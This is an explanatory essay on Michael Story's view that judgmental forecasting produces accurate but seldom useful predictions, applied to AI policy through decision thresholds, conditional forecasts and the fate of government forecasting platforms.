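# Michael Story on how forecasting can and cannot inform AI policy

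## Why Story thinks accurate forecasts go unused

Michael Story is a British forecaster who argues that people in his field, judgmental forecasting, have learned to make accurate forecasts but not useful ones. In judgmental forecasting, people rather than statistical models estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a missile test or a change of government. Such forecasts seem well suited to AI policy, since officials have to settle rules and budgets before they know what the technology will do. But Story's public statements mostly concern forecasting in general, and much of what his organisation, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, has written on AI policy comes from its executive director, James Newport. Applying Story's argument to AI is therefore partly an inference. If the argument does apply, officials could have much better forecasts about AI and still make the same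 decisions.

In 2011, when Story was a university student, he received an email from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist and psychologist seeking volunteers for forecasting research. Tetlock had already collected 82,000 predictions from 284 pundits over two decades and found them no better than chance on average, as Story recounts in Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015). The new research became the Good Judgment Project. Story answered around 100 questions a year for it, in return for $250 in vouchers, and became a superforecaster, a label for roughly the most accurate 2% of participants. He later worked for Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts and training; its website listed him as managing director. In 2022 he founded the Swift Centre, a nonprofit. By July of that year it had received $2 million from the Future Fund, a philanthropic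 grant-maker, according to the EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*.

### What the tournaments established

The Good Judgment Project was one of five academic teams in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Forecasters gave a probability and could revise it as often as they liked until the question closed.

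The organisers graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. The rule also makes honesty the best policy. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports r can expect a score of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², and that sum is smallest when r equals p. (The tournament itself used an older version that adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large.)

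Tetlock's team won, and because it had randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, it could partly explain why. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments of the first two years. A training module of about 45 minutes taught people to start from base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened), to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Forecasters who took it were more accurate for the rest of the year. Working in teams, where people could argue over their reasons, also improved accuracy. The largest gain came from putting the first year's 60 best performers together in five teams of twelve. On the doubled scale, these superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and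 0.26.

Luck explains little of this, since about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The team also combined its volunteers' forecasts into a single probability, then moved it closer to 0 or 100%, because the average forecast of many partly informed people tends to be too close to 50%. Its official forecasts beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

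Researchers now dispute how much the training and the teamwork contributed. The volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so some may have scored well by picking easy questions or by waiting until the outcome was nearly clear. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) controlled for these choices and found that the effects of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. The same choices helped to distinguish superforecasters from everyone else, which makes their lead harder to explain. Mellers's reply, *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, argues that choosing questions and timing well is part of a forecaster's skill, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. Her argument is reasonable for a tournament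 but less reassuring for a government, because forecasters who work for a government don't choose the question or the deadline.

### The missing list of questions

In 2015 Story told Quillette that the discovery of forecasting as a skill separate from subject expertise was "absolutely revolutionary" for intelligence organisations. But on 17 January 2022 he wrote on Twitter that, after years of work and more than 1,000 answered questions, it was "surprisingly hard" to find a forecast that had changed someone's course and brought them a meaningful benefit. Most people with a stake in forecasting seemed to him more interested in distinguishing good forecasters and methods from bad ones than in reading the forecasts.

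He explained the problem at more length in a podcast interview, Telling the Future's *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*. Researchers know a great deal about how to answer a given set of questions accurately, but decision makers rarely have a set of questions. They are more likely to have a vague worry about some country. A really valuable forecast is often a warning about something the client had not considered, and a forecaster who waits for the client to name a worry and then attaches a probability to it will never deliver that warning. Story described the usual practice as "firing these forecasts out into the void". He wants forecasters to stay very close to decision makers and learn what options they have.

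The design of forecasting tournaments supports Story's view. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock et al., 2014) defines them by their ability to reveal which people, teams or algorithms produce more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. Such a contest needs questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones, so IARPA's organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, as Kokotajlo notes. Many useful warnings would fall outside that range because they concern events that look improbable at first, and nobody can write a question about an event they haven't thought of. The scoring is also limited, because an average Brier score gives an inconsequential question the same weight as one on which a cabinet is about to act.

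Story noticed that his fellow forecasters tended to underrate Russia's willingness to be aggressive, so whenever they put a probability on an aggressive Russian move, he raised it by 10%. This worked well for him in the forecasting contest, which did not score whether the higher number would have led any official to act differently.

Story does not think the research was a waste. In the same interview, he said the field started from a low base and had to get the basics done before it could have much influence. His complaint is an insider's impression, and he did not present it as a survey of what became of those 1,000 forecasts. But others close to the research have reached a similar view. Karger, speaking alongside Tetlock in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, said researchers often start with the academic literature when they should start with the questions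 policymakers care about.

Story thinks accurate forecasts go unused partly because forecasting is fun. Posting as MWStory on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation, he wrote that forecasting's popularity as a hobby is "probably pretty distorting of priorities". Thousands of people in that community know forecasting from competitions that organisers have tuned for the players' enjoyment, and these people's opinions dominate discussion of what the field should do next. He gave the example of INFER, an American crowd-forecasting platform meant to inform government policy. He asked who reads its reports, whether the people writing its questions understand the policy options well enough to choose relevant forecasts, whether it had regular contact with senior officials who trusted it, and whether faster or broader forecasts would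 serve those officials better. Story argued that these questions hardly come up because participants cannot see the answers, but he did not claim that INFER was failing.

### Who would pay

Story judges whether forecasts are useful by whether anyone will buy them. Information ought to be worth more to its user than it costs to produce, he said in the Telling the Future interview, and if forecasters cannot manage that, "what are we doing?" A forecast that saves a ministry £50,000 fails this test if it costs £80,000 to make, however accurate the forecaster is, so Story cares about making forecasts cheap as well as relevant. The Swift Centre's own $2 million grant is a reasonable way to start a new organisation, but it does not pass the test, because it reflects a donor's hopes for the organisation rather than the value customers place on its forecasts.

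Story disputes the idea that prediction markets provide forecasts for free. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and onlookers can read the price as a probability. Traders have to get something out of taking part, and what they want is seldom what the client wants. Without a subsidy, one trader's profit is another's loss, so a well-informed trader has little reason to bet on an obscure regulatory question that nobody else is betting on. Story's objection has little to do with accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project's own comparisons, markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%.

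Prediction markets are legal in Britain, but unusual questions on Betfair Exchange, one of the country's largest betting sites, attract only trivial sums. Story cites this against the common American view that the law is to blame for the shortage of useful markets. People who have run markets inside companies also nearly always tell him that employees will trade for fun without pay but ignore the markets that management cares about, such as whether a deal will close or how much an acquisition will end up costing.

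The British comparison is no longer a good guide to demand. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), an essay by a trader who once ranked first on the forecasting site Manifold, puts the total volume of prediction markets at about $500 billion a year, with Kalshi and Polymarket each handling tens of billions a month. Many people will bet on events, but the essay's examples are bets on basketball players' statistics and the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes, and the trader sees very little money going into subsidies for markets on important questions. So the mismatch Story described persists despite the boom. A government could pay the subsidy itself, but it would then be buying forecasts, and his test would still apply.

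### Culture and public goods

Story accepts that institutions can be hostile to probabilities, which make people uncomfortable and feel like gambling. Many forecasters blame this hostility for the neglect of their work, but Story points out that some institutions adopted forecasting and then gave it up. They had evidently got over any distaste and still did not find the information worth the money.

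This point is fair but limited. Story named no such institution in the interview, and a trial may begin with one keen unit whose colleagues never shared its enthusiasm, in which case it can fail because of the culture that Story takes to be absent. His remarks to Quillette also suggest resistance unrelated to numbers. He said that nearly all intelligence organisations recruit by regional expertise, while the tournament indicated that an amateur with a good record will generally outperform an expert without one. Experts could resent that finding even if they were comfortable with probabilities.

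A second objection is that officials' reluctance to pay for forecasts may reflect their own incentives more than the forecasts' value, since officials do not profit personally from better decisions. Story, again as MWStory, replied that an argument of this type "proves too much". Even if salaried executives care too little about good predictions, business owners should care a lot, and they are not paying either. He could think of no better test of forecasts' value than the thousands of organisations whose survival depends on knowing what is coming.

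He overstates this slightly, since Good Judgment Inc. does sell forecasts and training, but the behaviour of firms mostly supports him. One commenter on *Forecasting is way overrated* observed that large organisations already rely on methods that combine quantitative models with expert judgment. So they do want forecasts, but mostly not the kind that tournaments produce, which is hard to explain by a general dislike of prediction.

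His reply is weaker where a forecast is a public good. A published estimate of some risk from AI may help hundreds of organisations a little, but none of them has a reason to pay for what it can read for free. This applies to businesses as well as ministries, so the unwillingness of businesses to pay doesn't settle the matter. In response to the 2026 essay, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, made a related argument that forecasting research belongs with public data projects such as Our World in Data and with policy think tanks, whose benefits are diffuse and hard to measure. The chief executive added that the institute's work had already informed some very important decisions, but that many of the details were confidential.

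Outsiders cannot check decisions that stay confidential. A donor who pays for forecasts as a public good still has to find out whether anybody used them, which is Story's original question. One participant in the same discussion, who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, was confident that organisations with very large budgets are interested in forecasting. But the participant expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with it.

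## Choosing questions that bear on a decision

Story wants forecasters to know what options a decision maker has. The natural next step is to forecast what would follow from each one. Story did not apply this to AI in the Telling the Future interview, but suppose an official is considering a law that would require AI developers to hold a licence before they train very large models. Forecasters in a tournament might estimate the chance of a serious AI incident by 2030, but that single estimate would give the official no reason to prefer one choice to the other. The official needs to know the chance of an incident with the law and the chance without it.

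Each of these is a conditional forecast, the probability that Y happens if X does, which forecasters write as P(Y | X). If X never happens, the forecast can't be scored and the organisers cancel the question. Someone who asks about two alternatives can therefore check only one of the answers.

### The nuclear forecasts of October 2022

The Swift Centre tried this approach in October 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine and Vladimir Putin had talked about using nuclear weapons. Writing in the online magazine UnHerd (2022), its forecasters gave a median estimate of 9% for the chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe before 30 April 2023, with individual estimates from 5% to 20%. They noted that if the risk stayed that high, the chance of getting through a decade without a nuclear explosion would be below 20%.

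A figure like this is alarming, but it gives an official little idea of what to watch for. So the Centre also asked how likely various milestones in the war were, and how likely a detonation would be in the 30 days after each one. These 30-day estimates can't be compared directly with the 9%, which covers more than six months. The Centre instead used a baseline of 1.3%, which is about what 9% comes to for any 30 days if spread evenly over the full period.

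| If this happens | Chance of it happening | Chance of a detonation in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine retakes Sievierodonetsk | 71% | 3.3% |
| Ukraine retakes Melitopol | 48% | 5.1% |
| Ukraine retakes Chaplynka | 44% | 5.5% |
| Russia loses all of Kherson and Zaporizhia oblasts | 31% | 3.2% |
| Ukraine retakes Mariupol | 21% | 1.6% |
| Ukraine drives Russia out of Donetsk and Luhansk oblasts | 18% | 1.2% |
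| Putin leaves office | 10.5% | 2% |

The forecasters put the monthly risk about four times higher if Russia lost Chaplynka, on the border of Crimea, but barely higher if it lost Mariupol, which would be a much heavier blow. They explained in their comments that they thought Ukraine could retake Mariupol only if the Russian lines had already collapsed, and that if Putin had not used a nuclear weapon by then, he probably never would. They were treating the city's fall as evidence of how the war had gone. A Western official who read the table as a list of consequences might conclude that helping Ukraine towards Mariupol is safer than helping it towards Melitopol, but the forecasts don't support that.

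About three weeks after its first estimate, the group lowered its estimate of the risk to 4%, then asked what a detonation would lead to. The Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* explains that the forecasters themselves suggested events that might follow, and the Centre refined these into 14 questions. This partly addresses Story's complaint that clients seldom arrive with a list of questions. Most of the forecasts came in pairs, one assuming a detonation and one assuming none. The group gave a 58% chance that a NATO country would send forces into Ukraine or its airspace within 90 days of a detonation, and a 0.6% chance without one. The figures for Putin leaving office were 44% and 4.2%. Individual estimates of the NATO response ranged from 1% to 90%, a deep disagreement that the averages don't show.

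Manifold's *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated by end of 2023?* resolved "no" because nobody detonated one. A forecaster who says 9% expects that outcome most of the time, so it is little evidence of whether 9% was right. The conditional forecasts are even harder to judge, because none of the events in the table happened before April 2023, so nobody can ever score those forecasts.

A Western government could not simply choose any of those events, but it could choose which weapons to send. The blogger Scott Alexander, who gave the Centre's headline figure as 9.1%, hoped that officials would one day weigh the benefits of sending Ukraine long-range missiles against, say, a 3.6% increase in the risk of nuclear escalation. The passage survives in *Swift Centre*, an archive page of his writing. A forecast of how much a decision would change a risk would be much closer to what Story is asking for.

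### When a new number changes the choice

Even a forecast about the right option may not change the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs £10 million and would prevent a possible £200 million loss. If the probability of the loss is p, the measure saves p × £200 million on average, so it is worth buying when p is above 10/200, or 5%. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which an action is worth its cost.

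If better forecasting moves the estimate from 20% to 22%, the official will still adopt the measure. If it moves the estimate from 4% to 6%, the official should switch from doing nothing to acting. A tournament would reward the two improvements equally, because when the true probability is p and a forecaster reports r, the expected Brier score is worse than the best achievable by (p − r)², which is 0.0004 in both cases.

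The same arithmetic shows how much a forecast is worth. Suppose the official's current estimate is 4%, and a new study is equally likely to lower it to 2% or raise it to 6%. At 2% the official does nothing, as before. At 6% the official spends £10 million to avoid an expected loss of £12 million, a gain of £2 million. There is a 50% chance of that gain, so the study is worth £1 million, and by Story's test nobody should pay more for it. An official who starts at 20% and expects the study to report 18% or 22% should pay nothing, because either result would lead to the same decision.

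The threshold depends on values as well as facts. Commoncog's *The Limits of Applied Superforecasting* recounts a survey in which Alexander asked members of the forum LessWrong whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Those who had paid for it gave it a 12% chance, slightly lower than the 15% or so given by those who had not, but they thought a small chance of a very long life was worth the price.

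For AI policy, the threshold may be harder to establish than the forecast. People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about how much to spend on avoiding it. Also, few measures would remove a risk entirely. If the £10 million measure prevented only a quarter of such losses, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. An official therefore needs to know how well the measure works, and a conditional forecast seems the obvious way to find out.

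### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a policy

A conditional forecast can give the wrong answer to that question even when the forecasters make no mistakes. An official wants to know what would happen if the government passed a law, but the forecast describes the cases where the law passes, and those cases may differ from the rest in other ways.

The Swift Centre ran into this problem with the 2024 US presidential election. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), Alexander picked out one claim from its forecasts, that "replacing Biden won't help the Democrats". The forecasters had actually said that the Democrats' chances were better if Biden was the candidate on election day than if he wasn't. But the party was more likely to replace Biden if the campaign was already going badly, so the forecast could be right even if replacing him would have helped. Alexander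 did not know whether the Centre had simplified its question for the article or made what he called a slight mistake.

Alexander used conditional forecasts a few months later, after Biden's poor debate with Donald Trump. In Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Markets Suggest Replacing Biden*, he combined figures from four forecasting sites and concluded that a replacement would add around 10 percentage points to the Democrats' chances, though Kamala Harris would add little or nothing. He acknowledged that the same problem applied, because if Biden recovered and easily won the next debate, he would be more likely both to keep the nomination and to win the election. The markets would therefore overstate the case for keeping him, though Alexander guessed by only a percentage point or two. Biden withdrew that July and Harris lost in November, but nobody can observe how Biden would have done.

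The distortion can be much larger than that, as an invented example about AI shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is highly dangerous. Legislators can see some of the signs, so they pass a licensing law 80% of the time if the danger is high and 20% of the time if it is low. The law works. It cuts the chance of a serious incident from 40% to 30% when the danger is high, and from 5% to 4% when it is low. Across 10,000 possible futures, the results look like this:

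| | Futures | Futures with a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| High danger, law passes | 2,400 | 720 |
| High danger, no law | 600 | 240 |
| Low danger, law passes | 1,400 | 56 |
| Low danger, no law | 5,600 | 280 |

The law passes in 3,800 futures, and 776 of them (20.4%) contain an incident. It fails in 6,200, and 520 of those (8.4%) contain an incident. Well-calibrated forecasters would report these figures, and an official who read them as effects would think the law more than doubles the risk. But the risk would be 11.8% if legislators passed the law in every future and 15.5% if they never passed it. The law therefore lowers the risk by 3.7 points, and it looks harmful only because most of the futures in which it passes are dangerous ones.

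The law can appear to do harm even if the link between danger and legislation isn't strong. If the law passed 60% of the time under high danger and 40% under low danger, forecasters would report 14.2% with the law and 12.8% without it.

Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* names the problem and illustrates it with a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. The problem affects prediction markets as much as panels of forecasters. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes two markets on Tesla's share price, one that cancels every bet unless the company fires Elon Musk and another that cancels every bet unless he stays. A higher price in the first market might mean that Tesla would do better without Musk, or that the board would fire him only if it had an excellent successor ready.

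The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives the example of an act that is equally likely to raise the chance of some outcome by three percentage points or by five. The president will commission a study and sign the act only if the study finds a five-point effect. Forecasts conditional on the act being signed will therefore show a five-point effect, although signing it without the study would raise the chance by four points on average.

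Conditional forecasts can still be useful. An insurer that sees the licensing law pass should expect a 20.4% chance of an incident, because the insurer did not help pass the law and can treat its passage as evidence. The problem arises for the person who decides whether the law passes, and Story wants forecasters to serve that person.

### What the repairs cost

One way to fix this is to state why the condition came about. Forecasters could assume that the licensing law passes because of a bargain over an unrelated budget bill, or fails because of one. They would then have no reason to infer anything about the danger, and would report 11.8% and 15.5%. Alexander used a similar approach in June 2024, when he asked the election forecaster Nate Silver for the Democrats' chances if Biden died of natural causes the next day. Silver said 50%, against 40% to 45% otherwise. But voters might react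 differently to a death than to a withdrawal, so specifying the cause can change which event the question is about. Such a condition will also almost never be met, so forecasters run almost no risk of being proved wrong. A government could avoid that by deciding at random. It might draw lots to choose which companies to inspect first, but it is unlikely to decide that way whether to pass a national law.

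Another repair is to condition on the danger level as well as the law. This takes four forecasts instead of two, and they show directly that the law cuts the risk by ten points when the danger is high and by one point when it is low. They can also change the decision. Suppose the law costs £10 million and an incident £200 million, so the law has to cut the risk by at least five points to be worth passing. The average cut is 3.7 points, which is too small, but the law is clearly worth passing if the danger is known to be high. It breaks even at a 44% chance of high danger. So the most useful question for forecasters may be how dangerous AI is, with no mention of the law. But someone would have to write resolution criteria (the rules that settle whether a forecast event happened) for "high danger", which is far harder than checking whether a law has passed. The repair also fails if legislators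 are also responding to something else that affects the risk, such as how careless the leading companies are.

Officials can also ask forecasters how the law would prevent an incident. A forecaster who answers that inspectors would catch faults before release is describing an effect of the law. One who answers that legislators would act only if they were frightened is treating the law as evidence of danger. Readers can make this distinction using the comments printed beside the Mariupol forecast, but they could not make it from the number alone.

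One drawback of asking forecasters for reasons is that forecasting loses some of what made it attractive. Its original promise, as Alexander put it in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), was that people could test who was right instead of trading arguments. Asking for reasons brings the arguments back, though they would at least come from people with good records. Explanations can't be given a Brier score, and a forecaster can be right about the number but wrong about the cause. Alexander also suspected that forecasters would become guarded if anyone published their full discussions. Still, for a decision about AI policy, asking for reasons seems the most practical of the repairs, since it needs neither a lottery nor an agreed measure of danger.

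### Measuring which questions are informative

Officials cannot ask forecasters about everything, so they need a way to rank possible questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to build one for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change it. The result was a tree of events that would each make extinction more or less likely. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own extinction forecast.

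The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to change their mind on learning the answer. A question about a shocking but almost impossible event scores close to zero, as does one about a likely event that would change nobody's view. The maximum score is 100%, for a question whose answer would remove all uncertainty about extinction.

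For comparison, the researchers took the ten AI questions with the most participants on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times more informative on average (p = 0.025). The best question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, and it scored 3.55%. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. This supports Story's suspicion that the questions forecasters enjoy answering are a poor guide to what is worth knowing. However, the comparison was rather unfair to the popular questions, since nobody had chosen them for their bearing on extinction. The ninefold figure is also very rough, because there were only eight forecasters and some of their answers were snap judgements made in a minute or less.

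Even the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response to them, scored only 6.34%. In a companion project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. The worried group ended at a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.12%. One of the best questions resolving by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication, and the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of that gap. Several such questions together might close more of it, but the researchers did not know how much the answers would overlap.

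A high value of information does not guarantee that a question matters to a decision, either. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a question gains policy relevance from its connection to an outcome policymakers care about, but the measure counts changes of belief wherever they occur. If the threshold for acting is 5%, an answer that moves an official's estimate from 20% to 30% does not change the decision.

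The trees also don't separate cause from evidence, because the researchers neither required the links between events to be causal nor asked the experts whether they were. In the worried experts' tree, extinction is more than twice as likely if there is a "warning shot", an early and visible AI incident short of catastrophe. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found this surprising. A warning shot suggests that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. The experts' estimate combines the two effects, and an official deciding how to respond to such an incident would need to know each one separately.

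The Forecasting Research Institute now lists conditional policy forecasts among its work, including forecasts about policies to reduce nuclear risk. These are closer to what Story has in mind, because the condition is one a government can choose. For the same reason, forecasters will have to explain in each forecast why the government chose it.

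## What the Swift Centre learned from trying to reach officials

Story thinks officials need a forecaster's reasons because reasons help them see what they could do. In an interview, he recalled Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser when the pandemic began, saying that some of the most useful material he received and passed around government was "not forecasting" but qualitative explanation of what was going on. By Story's account, this explanation helped people think about their options and the likely consequences. For a minister facing a new disease, the number of cases forecasters expect next month matters less than why they expect it, because the reasons can show how the disease spreads and how to stop it.

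The remark is second-hand and concerns one adviser in one crisis, but Cummings was sympathetic to forecasting. In February 2020, a reporter asked him whether he regretted hiring Andrew Sabisky, a self-proclaimed superforecaster with controversial views on eugenics. Dunn (2020) reports in *Better explanations translate into better predictions* that Cummings answered by recommending Tetlock's book over the work of political pundits. The article's title quotes Tetlock, who evidently sees no conflict between explanation and prediction.

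Some forecasters share Story's view. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final probabilities, and that the field's habits and incentives waste most of that value. The essay also promotes FutureSearch, a forecasting system designed to show its reasoning, so it isn't a disinterested source.

### Whether explanation counts as forecasting

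In 2026, Jared Peterson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the Cummings remark to argue against forecasting itself. He was replying to an essay in which Newport had called it sad that many political decisions do not depend on how accurately anyone predicts the world. Peterson thought this was how decisions work. He argued that forecasting assumes someone has already set out the options and only needs probabilities to choose between them. In practice, he said, people have to work out what the problem is, which parts matter and where they can intervene, and by then they have largely solved it.

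His example was a driver turning left across a busy junction. A forecast that the driver has a 99% chance of not being hit leaves out whether the car might hit someone else, whether people are on the crossing, and whether the oncoming cars are slowing because the lights have changed. The driver needs to understand the junction, and Peterson thinks a single probability can make people feel they understand a situation less.

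Newport replied that the driver is weighing probabilities without noticing. People would be more afraid of a zip line if its operator were drunk, although the fall would be just as bad, because they would think an accident more likely. He also argued that every policy rests on two predictions, one about what the world will be like and another about how the policy will change it. The causal reasoning behind those predictions is part of forecasting, so in his view Cummings was praising forecasting and rejecting only the single number at the end. Newport still wants forecasters to state and score that number, because scoring gives them a reason to be honest and makes it harder for other motives to distort the decision.

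Newport and Peterson disagree largely about what "forecasting" means. If it includes all the reasoning that leads to a probability, Newport is right about Cummings but has also accepted Peterson's practical point that a probability alone is of little use. Peterson's harder objection is about who decides what the problem is. A forecaster can explain very well how likely an AI system is to help someone make a biological weapon when the official's real difficulty is that three departments each think the matter belongs to another. Scoring the forecast cannot detect that the forecaster answered the wrong question.

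Scoring can also expose a wrong explanation only if the explanation makes predictions that someone later checks. An epidemiologist's account of how a virus spreads implies case numbers for next week, so errors in it can show up quickly. An account of how a licensing law would change AI companies' behaviour may take years to test, and nobody can test it if the law never passes. Newport's defence therefore works better for the pandemic than for much of AI policy.

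### What happens to a number inside a ministry

Before he joined the Swift Centre, Newport worked on spending and development policy at the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, and his essay draws on that experience. He wrote that senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at, while forecasters spend weeks debating the exact wording of questions those officials never asked. People building AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, had told him the same. Once their tools worked fairly well, they found that users wanted help identifying the important questions more than they wanted probabilities.

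If an official puts a raw percentage into a submission, the minister's private office (the staff who control what reaches the minister's desk) or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. If the number does reach the minister, the minister may not know what to do with it. Newport said he had worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly.

Newport still wants officials to use numbers, but mainly when talking to each other. In an ordinary policy meeting, two people can agree that an outcome is "likely" without noticing that one means 50% and the other 90%. Once they write the numbers down, they see that they are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why. He considers this the real benefit of forecasting, and complains that the field neglects it while pursuing better Brier scores. Decision makers, he wrote, don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more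 accurate than the next, provided the forecast isn't wildly wrong.

A simple calculation mostly supports him. Suppose again that officials face a possible £200 million loss, but in many separate decisions, with preventive measures equally likely to cost any amount from nothing to £200 million. The decision threshold is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. An estimate that is two percentage points off leads to the wrong choice only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability, which happens in one decision out of 50. Even then the mistake costs just £2 million on average, because the measure is worth close to what it costs. Across all the decisions, the error costs an average of £40,000.

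When two colleagues' forecasts are 40 points apart, at least one is wrong by 20 points or more. An error of 20 points leads to the wrong choice in one decision out of five. Each wrong choice costs £20 million on average, so the error costs an average of £4 million per decision. That is 100 times as much as the two-point error, because the cost rises with the square of the error. An office that has to choose between finding its large disagreements and hiring slightly better forecasters should start with the disagreements.

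This result depends on thresholds being evenly spread, which they are not when a cheap measure might prevent an enormous loss. If the thresholds all lay between 0 and 5%, mistaking a 2% risk for a 4% risk would cost £800,000 on average, 20 times as much as before. The cost of such a mistake also grows in proportion to the potential loss, and the losses people fear from AI are far larger than £200 million. Newport's dismissal of single digits is therefore sound for most government business but not for catastrophic risks, where moving from 1% to 3% triples the expected loss.

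Newport also wrote that if the final advice looks the same but officials reached it by structured reasoning that exposed hidden risks, "that is a victory". This standard is much easier to meet than Story's test, which was whether he could find a forecast that had changed what someone did. Better reasoning may well improve later decisions, but an outsider who sees the same advice as before cannot tell whether forecasting helped.

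### The platforms that governments closed

Story described to Telling the Future a pattern in which institutions try forecasting and then drop it. The best-documented case is American intelligence. From 2010, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people and was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it.

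The market had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took charge of it for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped to launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020. The Good Judgment Project had even less effect on reporting. The agencies circulated its training module to analysts, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to include its kind of forecasts in a finished report.

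To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these programmes. They classed 60% of the answers as concerning bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts, 56% as concerning decision makers' lack of interest, and 48% as concerning a lack of awareness that the forecasts were accurate. An answer could count under several headings. One former analyst had thought the market's users were "people who were bored" and did not have an actual job. Another interviewee said that the market's designers had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful", which is almost exactly Story's complaint.

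A third interviewee argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This goes well beyond Newport's point about single digits. It is hard to accept as a general rule, since an error of that size can do serious harm, but it may accurately describe how officials behave.

The interviews give less support to Story's emphasis on reasons. Only two of the 25 answers concerned distrust of methods that people could not follow. One other interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. But these figures come from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting initiatives permanent, which prompts people to talk about offices and budgets. The researchers also found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so officials who had never taken an interest in forecasting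 were probably under-represented.

Many interviewees thought the remedy was a senior champion with a budget who would ask to see the crowd's forecast. Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. If a champion is needed, a government may abandon useful forecasts because nobody senior has taken responsibility for them. A platform's closure is then weaker evidence than Story suggests that its forecasts were not worth the money.

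Other American programmes ended similarly. Horowitz, writing with others in Lawfare, counted a dozen forecasting initiatives that US defence and intelligence research agencies launched between 2008 and 2018, and found that nearly all had ended despite promising results. One had been credited with predicting the 2014 protests in Venezuela. Horowitz had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project.

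The British government started its own internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies estimated the chances of events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). In October 2020, participants answered questions about Mozambique. Their answers suggested a greater risk of jihadist activity than officials had assumed, and others in government then looked at the country more closely. Story wants forecasters to give this kind of warning, although it's not clear whether this one changed any policy.

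Cosmic Bazaar was still running in February 2023, when INFER (2023), the American platform Story had questioned, announced that the two platforms would compare forecasts on the same science and technology questions. Newport wrote in 2026 that the UK had closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar, but he gave no date or reason. INFER continues as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so governments still have at least one such platform.

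### Starting with the advice

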